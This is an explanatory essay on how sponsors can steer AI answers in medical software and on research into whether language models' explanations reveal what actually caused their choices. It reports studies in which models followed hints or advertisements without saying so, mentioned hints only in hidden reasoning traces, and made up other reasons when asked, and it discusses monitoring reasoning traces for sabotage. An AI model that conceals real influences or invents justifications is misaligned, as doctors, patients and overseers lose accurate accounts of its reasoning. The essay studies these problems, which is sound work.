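Salvi and colleagues found that sponsored choices were associated less with praise for the sponsored books than with lukewarm descriptions of the others. Conversations were more likely to end in a sponsored choice when the models attached more caveats to the other books or described them more flatly. The study did not control when the models did this, so the association doesn't establish that it caused the choices. It does suggest that measuring claim uptake can miss some favouritism. An explanation could repeat none of the telmisartan advertisement's claims and still favour telmisartan by dwelling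 on amlodipine's side effects.

Participants seemed about equally attached to their books, however they had chosen them. When offered a dollar instead, 30 to 39% in each group kept the book. After the researchers revealed the sponsorship, that share fell by about 5 points in the groups that had faced persuasion. A doctor might be just as content with telmisartan, and that would be equally weak evidence that the sponsor hadn't chosen it. However, the size of the effect may not carry over to prescribing, because books are a matter of taste and a doctor can use medical knowledge to judge a sales pitch.

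### Advertisements woven into the answer

An operator can put an advertisement in an answer by naming the sponsor in the model's instructions. More elaborate designs hold an auction among advertisers and modify the answer for the winner. To protect quality, some of these designs check that the new answer stays close in meaning to the one the model would otherwise have given. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* points out that closeness to the original answer doesn't measure how much the user benefits. For example, a sponsor can pay for an answer to recommend telmisartan instead of amlodipine, and the new answer can match the original except for the name of the drug.

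People find advertisements hard to spot when they are woven into a chatbot's answers. In an experiment reported in *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), participants used a chatbot that included personalized advertisements in its answers. Depending on the condition, 67 to 88% noticed products or brands, but fewer recognized them as advertising. When the chatbot displayed a "sponsored" icon, about half of the participants said they hadn't noticed it.

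Software might detect a sponsor's influence better than people do, at least when the persuasion is clumsy. In the book experiment, the models wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others when they persuaded openly, and 29 more when they were told to hide the persuasion. With neutral placement, the wording was practically the same for sponsored and other books. A classifier could use that imbalance, but it would have less evidence in the cases where readers most need help. It would have almost none in a short answer that names one drug and gives two true reasons. Only a comparison of answers with and without the operator's instruction would reveal the sponsor's influence there, and an outsider who can't remove the instruction can't make that comparison.

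Some steering can't be disclosed by labeling a particular sentence. Qiu and Mei give the example of advice to check reviews before buying, which could be neutral or could promote a review site. The search company Perplexity reportedly tried and then phased out sponsored follow-up questions, which let advertisers influence what users asked next. In the doctor's case, a model could suggest comparing the four drugs by how well each dose lasts through the night, which is a reasonable comparison but might also be the one on which the sponsor's drug does best.

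### Whose duty it is to disclose

One view is that the operator has to tell the doctor about the sponsor. The operator signed the contract and can put the same label on every answer. It also knows whether the page already carries a label, and the model doesn't have that information. American regulators have treated a ranking as deceptive when it looks objective but secretly depends on payment, and they can fine a company. When Air Canada's chatbot promised a refund policy that didn't exist, the airline eventually had to honour it. Wu and colleagues want websites, as well as model developers, to be held responsible for what their chatbots do, because most of the models they tested would favour the user more if the website instructed them to.

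The developers' published commitments let operators decide much of what models tell users about sponsors. OpenAI and Anthropic say that advertisers don't influence answers, but those assurances apply only to the companies' own chatbots. A firm that sells software to doctors may use the same models with its own instructions.

On the other view, a model that recommends a sponsor's product in its own voice should disclose the sponsor, whatever the operator has done. *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI* (Stocker and Lehr, 2025) describes developers, platforms and advertisers as "shadow principals" that an AI agent may also serve without the user's knowledge. Users delegate work because they can't do all of it themselves, which makes it hard for them to discover whom else the agent serves. In the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*,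 Sally Hubbard argues that policymakers must either make agents work for their users or make sure users understand when an agent works for a corporation.

The operator seems better placed to have the main duty of disclosing a sponsor, because a fixed label is easy to inspect. A model's disclosures vary from answer to answer, and two judges can disagree about whether an answer contains one. But if the doctor copies the recommendation into her patient's notes, the label stays on the screen. The next doctor to read the notes, who has never seen the software, will learn of the sponsor only if the copied text mentions it. Models should therefore mention a sponsor by default, even if this may repeat what the page already shows.

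Neither kind of disclosure would undo the sponsor's instruction. In the book experiment, the label didn't change how the models wrote about the books, and most participants were still persuaded. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial objectives altogether. For the doctor's software, that would mean deleting the line about telmisartan.

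## Whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons

The fictional doctor's model gives the once-daily dose as its reason for recommending telmisartan. An explanation is *plausible* to the degree that it convinces a reader, and *faithful* to the degree that it matches what caused the answer. The model's explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the model would choose telmisartan just as often without the once-daily claim and less often without the advertisement. An explanation such as "I chose telmisartan because its name appears six times above your question" might be perfectly faithful but would not convince a doctor.

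*Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) describes unfaithful explanations that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave for its answers to a medical licensing exam question. The question asks for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old woman with signs of an eating disorder who collapsed at cheerleading practice. The model's explanations almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of further treatment. They never cited her mental state on arrival, although removing that fact from the question changed the model's answers more than removing any other. A doctor would see nothing odd in these explanations. There may even be good medical grounds for relying on her mental state, so an unfaithful explanation can accompany a sound recommendation.

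People also leave out real influences when they explain their choices. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when asked, almost all denied that position had mattered. A doctor who says that a sales visit didn't affect her prescribing may likewise be sincere but wrong. Models are easier to check, because researchers can run paired comparisons on them.

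Many researchers have trusted the written reasoning anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 42 medical AI papers that used chain of thought (reasoning that a model writes out step by step). Sixteen of them treated it as a way to make the model interpretable.

### How the hint experiment works

The most common test of faithfulness uses multiple-choice questions and has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
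2. Ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those responses mention the hint.

The third step identifies individual answers that the hint probably changed, which the drug-advertising experiment couldn't do. A few of these "switched" answers may have nothing to do with the hint, because a model that is guessing might move to a particular wrong answer by chance. This seldom happens when the model is confident in the right answer.

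Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which found that suggested answers and similar features of a prompt could change what models chose without appearing in their explanations. In an example inspired by that work, Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to choose between a man and a woman for a nursing job. In 100 trials, it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and character, but never gender.

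In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers led by Yanda Chen, most of them at Anthropic, tried six kinds of hint on two models that write reasoning traces. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of the traces where the hint had changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%, according to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026).

Young then ran a larger version on 12 models with publicly available weights. He asked each model 498 questions, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. The models acknowledged the hint in their traces in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained almost none of the variation.

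The kind of hint mattered, and so did the way of counting:

| What the hint told the model | Judge: the trace relied on the hint | Phrase search first, then judges |
|---|---|---|
| You chose C in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes the answer is C | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the question's data list C as the answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects C | 77.7% | 80.6% |
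| Someone got C from the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

(The sixth kind of hint moved the target answer to the top of the list. It changed only 186 answers.)

Claude Sonnet 4 produced the first column by judging whether the reasoning depended on the hint. For the second, software searched the traces for telltale phrases, and three other models judged the traces that had none. A phrase match shows only acknowledgement, while Sonnet's test is closer to attribution. This difference may explain most of the gap between the columns for the professor hint. Nearly all the traces mentioned the professor, but in many of them the model seems to have then argued for his answer as if it had reached it independently. An advertisement is probably more like the professor hint than like a leaked answer key, because it is an outsider's endorsement of one option.

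These rates are hard to compare across studies. Young measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the 2025 figure. He suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. If a company advertised its model as "90% faithful", a hospital would learn very little from that figure unless the company also published the hints and the judge's instructions.

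### What the trace contains and the answer leaves out

The doctor usually sees the answer and not the trace. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the two separately for words connected with each hint. In the 10,506 cases where a model followed the hint, he found:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits it |
|---|---|---|
| Trace mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Trace omits it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

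In more than half of the cases, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning trace but not in its answer. This rate varied widely between models. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its traces and in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, mentioned the hint only in the trace in 19.6% of cases.

This comparison can overcount mentions of the hint in the traces. Young's search words include "consistent", "source" and "evaluation", and a trace can run to thousands of tokens. A trace that says a symptom is "consistent with" an infection would count as mentioning the hint about an earlier answer. Running the same search on traces written without any hint would show how many matches are accidental. The answers may omit the hint only because they are short. The prompt told the models to select exactly one option, and an answer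 that is little more than a letter leaves out all reasons, including the hint. *Lie to Me* describes the models as suppressing what they had recognized, but a word count cannot show that.

Even with those corrections, the traces would probably still contain more about the hints than the answers do. So it matters quite a bit for the doctor whether her software lets her open the trace.

### When the user asks

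A suspicious doctor might ask the model why it didn't recommend amlodipine. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this kind of question on three open models. For example, they asked for the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, a list that nearly always included Einstein. Then they inserted an instruction to avoid him into the model's reasoning trace, let the model continue from there, and afterwards asked why Einstein was missing.

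Some of the inserted sentences gave a presentable reason, for example that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. Others were extreme and said that the model hated humans. The table shows how often each model dropped the expected item and how often it later gave the inserted reason as its own:

| Model | Dropped the item (presentable) | Disclosed (presentable) | Dropped the item (extreme) | Disclosed (extreme) |
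|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.4% | 35.3% | 73.6% | 5.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 92.9% | 70.9% | 91.9% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.1% | 14.2% | 92.2% | 1.0% |

When the models did not disclose the inserted reason, they generally made up another, such as wanting to include a variety of fields. Hao and colleagues also found that activity patterns associated with sycophancy and deception were strong inside the models while they wrote these replies. This is suggestive, but such patterns are a rough measure and don't establish that a model intended to deceive anyone.

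The disclosure rates for DeepSeek-R1 may be too low, because Hao and colleagues put the follow-up question to all 30,000 responses, including those in which the item was still on the list and there was nothing to disclose. If all of DeepSeek-R1's disclosures came from lists that had changed, its rate for presentable reasons would rise from 35.3% to 63% (35.3 out of 56.4). Its rate for extreme reasons would rise only from 5.1% to about 7%.

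### Tests on medical questions

A hint experiment checks one cause that the researchers chose in advance. To check every fact in a question, Matton and colleagues compared how much a model's answers change when each fact is removed with how often its explanations cite that fact. If the explanations are faithful, they should cite the facts with large effects most often.

For the first number they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. Suppose that with the advertisement in its context the doctor's model chooses telmisartan 48% of the time, amlodipine and lisinopril 20% each, and chlorthalidone 12%. Without the advertisement, the figures are 35%, 25%, 25% and 15%. The effect of the advertisement is

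$$0.35\ln\frac{0.35}{0.48} + 2 \times 0.25\ln\frac{0.25}{0.20} + 0.15\ln\frac{0.15}{0.12} \approx 0.034$$

Suppose that removing the patient's age moves only two points from telmisartan to amlodipine, which gives an effect of about 0.001, and that removing his wish for a single daily tablet changes nothing. The explanations, however, cite these facts in the opposite order:

| Fact in the context | Effect on the answers | Explanations that cite it |
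|---|---|---|
| The advertisement | 0.034 | 5% |
| The patient's age | 0.001 | 50% |
| His wish for one tablet a day | 0 | 90% |

The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two columns, which can run from −1 to 1. Here it is about −0.9. If the explanations cited the advertisement 90% of the time instead of 5%, the score would rise to about 0.47. It would still be well short of 1, because they would go on citing the single daily tablet, which made no difference. (This example counts only explanations of the original question. Matton and colleagues also include those written after a fact has changed.)

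A correlation depends on the pattern of the effects, not their size, so the score would be the same if all three effects were ten times smaller. A bad score therefore doesn't show that an advertisement changed many answers. Showing that still requires a paired comparison.

Matton and colleagues applied the method to 30 exam questions that each described a patient. They used GPT-4o to remove one fact at a time and collected 50 responses to each version. Of the three models tested, all now old, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the ranking is unreliable. The scores suggest that the explanations carried some information, though not much, about which facts had affected the answers. On the question about the cheerleader, Claude scored −0.27, with an interval from −0.75 to 0.22.

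*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models: ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 questions from the same collection. When the hint was wrong, ChatGPT followed it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. Accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points.

Claude acknowledged the wrong hint in 51% of cases, while the other two models almost never did. The researchers detected acknowledgements by searching for set phrases, so they may have missed some subtle ones. When the model was given the wrong hint, a doctor using Claude would have been about as likely to get a wrong answer as one using the other models, but more likely to learn why it was wrong.

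The size of these effects is probably a poor guide to the effects of advertising. A user who simply states that B is correct is close to giving an instruction and offers the model no argument to repeat. An advertisement is less like an instruction, but its selling points make it easier for a model to write an explanation that sounds independent.

Afolabi and colleagues also had each model quote the words in the question on which each step of its reasoning rested. They then blacked out those words one step at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer, which they took as likely evidence that the stated steps often didn't produce it. That conclusion seems too quick, because an answer can have several real reasons and survive the removal of any one. A doctor who suspects pneumonia because of a fever, a cough and a shadow on the lung X-ray might still suspect it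 if one of the three were missing. The researchers accept that removing steps one at a time can't capture how they combine.

They also report that removing words corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than it spoiled right ones, but this does not mean the models did better without their reasons. Accuracy over all the questions fell by one to five points when words were missing. The two rates refer to very different groups. ChatGPT got only about eight of the 100 questions wrong, and it may well have been unsure of those eight, so almost any disturbance could have changed its answers to them.

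In a separate test, five physicians and ten lay people rated the three models' replies to 30 health questions from an online forum. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the lay people rated all three about equally well. How plausible a reply seemed to lay readers was therefore a poor guide to its accuracy. Faithfulness is even harder to judge, because not even a physician can tell from a single reply whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones.

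### Why models leave a cause out

The most innocent possibility is that the model has no access to what caused its answer. Any reason it gave would then be an inference about itself, much as it would be for a person. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* describes how outside information could influence an answer without the model hiding anything. Reasoning involves many small choices, and the information can tilt them while each step still sounds sensible. For example, an advertisement might lead the model to consider convenience a little sooner or give it slightly more weight, without the model ever mentioning the advertisement.

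Lack of access can explain missing attributions, but it explains missing acknowledgements poorly. When Young's models discussed the hint in the trace but left it out of the answer, they were evidently able to put it into words. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, Qwen3-235B gave the inserted reason about four times as often when it was presentable as when it was extreme. Both kinds of reason appeared in the same trace, so the difference probably comes more from what the model has learned not to write than from lack of access.

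Training could teach such habits without anyone intending it. People who rate answers may well prefer a tidy medical rationale to an admission that an advertisement swayed the answer. Young also hypothesizes that a model rewarded only for its final answer may learn to keep the hint in its trace, where it is useful, and leave it out of its visible reply, where it could look suspicious. He reports that in the 2025 experiments, training made models exploit hints more often, but fewer than 2% of their traces mentioned the hints. To test the idea properly, researchers would need to give the same hints to copies of one model saved before and after each stage of its training.

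A model's explanation can leave out the real reason for an answer even when that reason is not shameful. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o which of two volunteers, a rich man and a poor one, was incompetent. Both models sensibly declined to choose and explained that the description was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, both models frequently picked one of the men, even though the description was no clearer. Safety training had probably taught them to decline when a question touches on social class, but their explanations didn't mention this.

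Models may leave out the hint simply because their answers are short. This explanation is the easiest to test, because if it is right, asking for a longer answer should make them mention the hint. Brevity may account for many of the omissions in Young's short multiple-choice answers. It fits the medical hint test less well, because Claude was the model that acknowledged the hints, even though Afolabi and colleagues limited it to 300 tokens and left the other models at their default settings.

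Finally, an operator may have told the model to keep its instructions confidential. That can't be the general explanation, since models also fail to mention hints that came with no request for secrecy. But it could matter a lot in a commercial product, where only someone who can edit the operator's instructions can test it.

One experiment could compare all four explanations. Researchers would keep the telmisartan advertisement fixed and vary the rest of the prompt. They could ask for a longer explanation, ask for a list of everything in the context that came from a company, or add a line from the operator permitting the model to discuss sponsors. If acknowledgement rose from 30% to 95% when the doctor asked for the list, the model was able to report the advertisement but normally didn't. If only the operator's permission made a difference, the problem would be confidentiality. If only retraining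 the model increased acknowledgement, habits from training would be the most likely cause.

### What an unmentioned hint proves

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that researchers have read too much into the hint experiments. A model's calculation is spread over billions of numbers, so any account of it in a few sentences has to leave things out. An explanation that omits the hint may be incomplete but accurate in what it includes.

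Their best evidence comes from swapping reasoning between runs. Applied to the doctor's question, the method would work like this. The researchers take a trace that the model wrote after reading the advertisement but that never mentions it. They attach that trace to the question without the advertisement and let the model finish. If telmisartan then becomes more likely than with an ordinary trace, the reasoning itself must have carried some of the influence. In symbols, with $x$ for the plain question, $c$ for the reasoning written without the hint, $c_h$ for the reasoning written with it, and $p_h$ for the probability of the hinted answer, the indirect effect is

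$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\left[p_h(x, c_h) - p_h(x, c)\right]$$

For the hint about a Stanford professor, Zaman and Srivastava found a positive effect, averaged over many questions, in all three small models they tested and on all three sets of questions. The written reasoning therefore did more than justify an answer already chosen.

This fairly corrects the claim that written reasoning is worthless, but it would only partly reassure the doctor. If the advertisement led the model to emphasize convenience in its trace, and convenience then led it to telmisartan, the explanation would accurately report the role of convenience but omit the advertisement's influence, which is what she would want to know about.

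Zaman and Srivastava's other argument is less convincing. They drew many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a group of $k$ would mention the hint. With the professor hint, that chance rose steadily with $k$, reaching nearly 90% for one model at $k = 16$. They take the rise as a sign that single explanations are merely incomplete. But the chance of at least one mention can't fall as the group grows. A model that mentioned the hint at random in 13% of its responses would also reach 89% with 16 tries, and the doctor reads only one response. They can reply that the chance stayed nearly flat for other kinds of hint in the small models, so something about the professor hint made it easier to mention. That shows that the kind of hint matters, as Young also found.

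They also admit that the model they used to detect mentions was unreliable, with a precision of 36% and a recall of 31%. When they limited two of their other tests to explanations that contained no words from the hint, the conclusions stayed the same.

In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, asks whether a trace can be incomplete and still contain enough information for developers to monitor a model. METR first repeated Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and got the same result within the margin of error. It then replaced the multiple-choice questions with hard maths problems whose answers the models couldn't guess, and wrote clues of varying difficulty. Some clues gave the answer, while others were puzzles that a model had to work out in writing before it could use them.

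When the clues were difficult, METR found only three of 21,272 traces in which the model plausibly neither showed the steps nor mentioned the clue. METR also had another model read each trace, without seeing the clue, and decide whether the solver had used one. This detector caught 99.3% of the cases in which the solver had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the others. It did about as well on easy clues that the trace didn't openly acknowledge.

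This is quite good news for someone worried about an AI system planning elaborate sabotage, because such a plan would probably require written reasoning. A model can be influenced by the telmisartan advertisement without writing any reasoning about it, so the advertisement is more like the easy clues, which METR found that models often used without mentioning. The detector also had an advantage because the solvers couldn't do these problems by themselves, so a correct answer without a proper derivation showed that they had used a clue. A model can easily make a sound case for telmisartan with or without an advertisement, and a reader of the trace would have to notice that it gave convenience slightly too much weight.

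One might also object that hints are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) avoids them by looking for contradictions in models' answers to ordinary questions. In a medical version, one would ask a model whether telmisartan works better than amlodipine and, in a separate conversation, whether amlodipine works better than telmisartan. If the model answers yes both times, with a different argument for each, at least one of the arguments can't be the real basis for its answer. The paper finds that models trained to reason at length contradict themselves this way less often than others, but still do so sometimes.

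### Training models to report influences

If training is partly why models don't disclose influences, it might also help them disclose more. Rewarding models only for correct answers doesn't seem to be enough. According to Young, this made the traces only modestly more faithful in the 2025 experiments, and the gains soon levelled off.

A more direct method is verbalization fine-tuning, which Turpin and colleagues proposed in 2025. It trains a model to say when it is exploiting a cue to earn a reward. Zaman and Srivastava question how well this training generalizes, because the tests closely resembled the training examples. A model that has learned to write "I followed the professor's suggestion" may still not disclose that an advertisement made convenience look more important. They would rather reward models for revealing real influences than for mentioning toy ones.

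In December 2025, OpenAI announced a different approach, which it calls confessions. After the model has answered, it writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions and where it cut corners. Training rewards that report only for honesty, so an admission doesn't lower the reward for the answer. This addresses the pressure to keep the answer tidy. But the report would help the doctor only if her software displayed it, and the model still couldn't report causes it is unable to detect.

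Training a model to attribute its recommendations to advertisements would also require correctly labeled examples. Researchers could get these from paired comparisons, then reward the attribution only where the choices had shifted and penalize false attributions. The model might learn that advertisements tend to sway it when several drugs are about equally good. It could then warn the doctor that the telmisartan advertisement was likely to have affected its choice, but it still couldn't tell her whether the advertisement had done so in her patient's case.

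## What disclosure can do for clinicians and patients

If a checker accepts any of the doctor's four blood pressure drugs, a model that recommends telmisartan every time will get the same perfect score as one that weighs all four carefully. Her patient might notice a difference, because the drugs have different side effects. Amlodipine can make the ankles swell, lisinopril gives some people a cough, chlorthalidone can bring on gout, and telmisartan can raise potassium, which matters if he takes a potassium supplement. The drugs may also differ in price. A hospital that checked only for agreement with guidelines would have found no problem in the drug-advertising experiment by Omar and colleagues.

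Commercial bias can also lie outside the text of the answer. In *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots*, Wójcik, Domienik-Karłowicz and Rulkiewicz (2026) argue that evaluators should examine the whole product, including its sources, its links and what the user can do next. Two chatbots can give the same sound advice, but one only suggests seeing a clinician while the other offers a one-click appointment at an affiliated clinic. The doctor's software could likewise describe all four drugs fairly and then offer a ready-made prescription for only one.

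Wójcik and colleagues found five studies that directly examined the output or use of health chatbots. None showed that an owner or a source of revenue was steering users, and one found less commercial bias in models' answers than in ordinary web searches.

### Advertising in AI tools for doctors

*Clinical decision support* is software that gives clinicians advice about a specific patient or case. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers medical questions from the research literature, is one of the best known. OpenEvidence reports that more than 40% of American physicians use it daily (Paragi, 2026, *OpenEvidence Assessment*). The tool is free to healthcare professionals, and advertising covers its costs.

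OpenEvidence states that its answers and its advertisements come from "fully unconnected systems", that it marks advertisements clearly, and that advertisers will never be able to influence the answers. Its advertising policy, last updated in August 2024, also allows "contextual advertising" and "native advertisements". Contextual advertising usually matches advertisements to what the reader is looking at, and native advertisements imitate the format of the surrounding content.

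Both statements can be true if the doctor's question helps to select an advertisement, such as one for a blood pressure drug, but nothing from the advertisement reaches the model. "Fully unconnected" would overstate the separation, but the advertisement could not change the answer. The bigger risk would then be that a doctor in a hurry mistakes a native advertisement for part of the answer.

The list of forbidden advertising in OpenEvidence's policy includes alcohol, tobacco and gambling but not prescription drugs. OpenAI doesn't allow prescription drug advertisements in ChatGPT. Clicking an advertisement on OpenEvidence can take a doctor to a sponsored area within the site. OpenEvidence can change its policy at any time by posting a new version.

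Doximity, a professional network for doctors, has a similar assistant called Doximity Ask, which it describes as free to verified users and able to answer clinical questions with references. Doximity's *Terms of Service* mention separate agreements under which the company provides advertising or sponsored content, but that doesn't mean any of this content appears beside Ask's answers or enters the model's context.

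More than 80% of American physicians belong to Doximity's network, according to MedCity News. They often use its tools on their own devices because the tools aren't integrated with hospital record systems, so a hospital may know little about which AI products its doctors consult or what those products' advertisers have paid for.

Advertisers can also reach doctors inside electronic health record systems. Doceree's *Ad Placement Policy* (2025) sets the rules for an advertising network whose messages, under names such as Drug Spark and Co-Pay Spark, appear in these systems and similar software. If a hospital's AI assistant copied everything on the doctor's screen into its context, it could pick up such a message along with the patient's history.

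### The Practice Fusion case

Drug companies paid to influence prescribing software before language models existed. Practice Fusion made electronic health records software that showed doctors alerts while they treated patients. In January 2020 it agreed to pay $145 million to end criminal and civil investigations, according to the Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*.

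Practice Fusion admitted soliciting and receiving kickbacks from a major opioid maker in exchange for using its software to influence prescriptions. It had asked for nearly $1 million to create a pain alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and had promoted the deal as a good return on investment. The opioid maker's marketing department financed the payment and helped design the alert.

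The government also alleged that Practice Fusion had made 13 similar deals with drug companies. It alleged that drug companies helped choose the guidelines behind the alerts, set the criteria for showing them, and in some cases wrote the text. The alerts did not always reflect accepted medical standards. Practice Fusion settled the allegations without any finding of liability.

The pain software generated more than 230 million alerts between 2016 and 2019, according to court documents cited in MedCity News' *Practice Fusion allegedly weaponized EHRs in kickback scheme*, so the payment was less than half a cent per alert. If one alert in 10,000 had changed a prescription, more than 23,000 prescriptions would have changed.

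A company that chooses the guideline behind an alert can bias the alert without saying anything false. The alert can quote the guideline accurately, and a doctor who looks it up will find that it is real. But she won't see the guidelines the company passed over, just as she won't see the trials an advertiser left out of its advertisement.

Investigators would find the influence of the telmisartan advertisement harder to describe than that of Practice Fusion's alerts. The alerts had criteria for when they appeared, so someone could read these and work out which patients would trigger an alert. An advertisement in a model's context has no such criteria. It changes the chance that the model recommends a drug by different amounts in different cases, and the operator who inserted it may not know by how much. The contract, the payment and the inserted text would still leave records. Practice Fusion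 had to publish documents about its conduct, and *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay Largest Criminal Fine*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Vermont, links to more than 400 of them.

The settlement went further than requiring a "Sponsored" label. It required an independent oversight organization to approve any sponsored decision support before Practice Fusion could introduce it. The charges were under the Anti-Kickback Statute, which concerns payments for influencing care that federal health programs cover. Liability depends on the payment and its purpose, so a company can't defend a paid alert simply by showing that the drug was medically acceptable. The statute therefore addresses commercial bias better than any test of correctness would, at least where someone paid for the bias.

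### What American device law asks for

Some decision support counts as a medical device in the United States, which brings it under the FDA's oversight. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software for clinicians can escape that status if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains in non-binding guidance. Roughly, the software must:

1. not analyze medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor;
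2. work from medical information about the patient or from other medical information, such as studies and guidelines;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing her judgement;
4. enable her to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

Under the third condition, FDA treats a list of treatments as a recommendation, even if the software ranks them, but treats one specific treatment as a directive unless it is the only clinically appropriate option. The doctor's patient has four appropriate options, so software that answered only "telmisartan" would seem to be a device. Software that listed all four with telmisartan at the top might not be, although the advertiser would gain almost as much from the ranking.

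For the fourth condition, the guidance gives two nearly identical examples of programs that rank treatments by searching a database of clinical studies. The one for cancer drugs passes because it explains how it selected the studies and ranked the drugs, identifies the full reports, and points out the studies that best match the patient. The one for depression fails because the doctor can't get the full reports or see which studies match. Another example, about follow-up after a mammogram, fails because the doctor has no information about the key variables that influenced the recommendations.

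An advertisement that moved telmisartan to the top of a list would be such a variable. It may also fail the second condition, because FDA expects medical information that isn't about the patient to be independently verified, supported by evidence and free of material omissions. Few advertisements would meet that standard. One could therefore reasonably argue that software with an advertisement in its context fails two of the four conditions. But this is an inference from general wording, and the guidance explicitly does not cover the labeling of decision support that drug companies distribute. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington also criticizes the guidance for not addressing AI or tools for consumers.

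The word "basis" fits language models poorly because a model's explanation may not match what caused its choice. Ordinary software that matches a patient to a guideline can display the rule it applied. With a language model, the doctor could check every study it cites, find them all sound, and agree that telmisartan is a good drug for her patient. She would have reviewed a basis for the recommendation, but she still would not know what caused the model to choose that drug.

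The guidance discusses automation bias, people's tendency to rely too much on suggestions from an automated system. Independent review is a good defence against wrong suggestions, because the doctor may spot the error. It works less well when the system favours one acceptable drug over another, since even a doctor who reviews the suggestion carefully will probably agree with it.

### Rules on drug advertising

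American rules on drug promotion apply mainly to the companies that make and distribute the drugs. An advertisement that claims benefits for a prescription drug generally has to give a fair account of the risks too. Suppose the telmisartan advertisement ends with a proper paragraph about pregnancy and high potassium. The model might mention the once-daily dose in its explanation and leave out the risks. The manufacturer would have followed the rule, but the doctor would read only the favourable part of the advertisement. It isn't obvious whether the manufacturer, the operator or nobody would be responsible for the omission.

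The European Union bans advertising prescription drugs to the public but allows companies to advertise them to people qualified to prescribe them. A regulator can check whether a printed advertisement appeared in a medical journal or a women's magazine. A general chatbot may get the same question about telmisartan from a doctor and from a patient, and it can't reliably distinguish between them.

EU law also defines the advertising of medicines partly by its purpose of promoting their prescription, supply, sale or use. A model's paragraph about telmisartan reads the same whether it came from an advertisement or a textbook, so a regulator would have to look at why the operator inserted the text it was based on. Having no connection with the manufacturer wouldn't by itself exempt the operator, because the European Court of Justice ruled in 2009 that information about a medicine can count as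 advertising even if it comes from an independent third party.

*Advertising and large language models* (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that UK rules restrict healthcare providers from claiming to be better than identifiable competitors. But if a patient asks a chatbot to name the best retinal surgeon, the model may make a comparison that a clinic couldn't publish. The answer may favour a clinic that has posted a lot of praise for itself online. Crossman and colleagues don't think advertising in language models is inherently incompatible with medicine, but they ask how companies should label it in health answers and declare conflicts of interest.

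### Whether a warning protects the reader

Telling people about a conflict of interest can leave them worse off. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, volunteers guessed the value of the coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Some advisers were paid more when the volunteer's guess was accurate, and others when it was high. The advisers paid for high guesses suggested about $20 on average when their incentive was secret, and about $24 when it was disclosed. Volunteers discounted the advice after the disclosure, but by less than the advisers had inflated it.

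Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. They also suggested that advisers may have felt that exaggerating was fairer once the other person had been warned.

A model has no pay to protect, and in the experiment with book recommendations, adding "Sponsored" labels did not change how the models wrote. The problem is more likely to reappear among the operator's staff, who might accept pushier text from sponsors once every answer carried a warning. They could tell themselves that doctors had fair notice.

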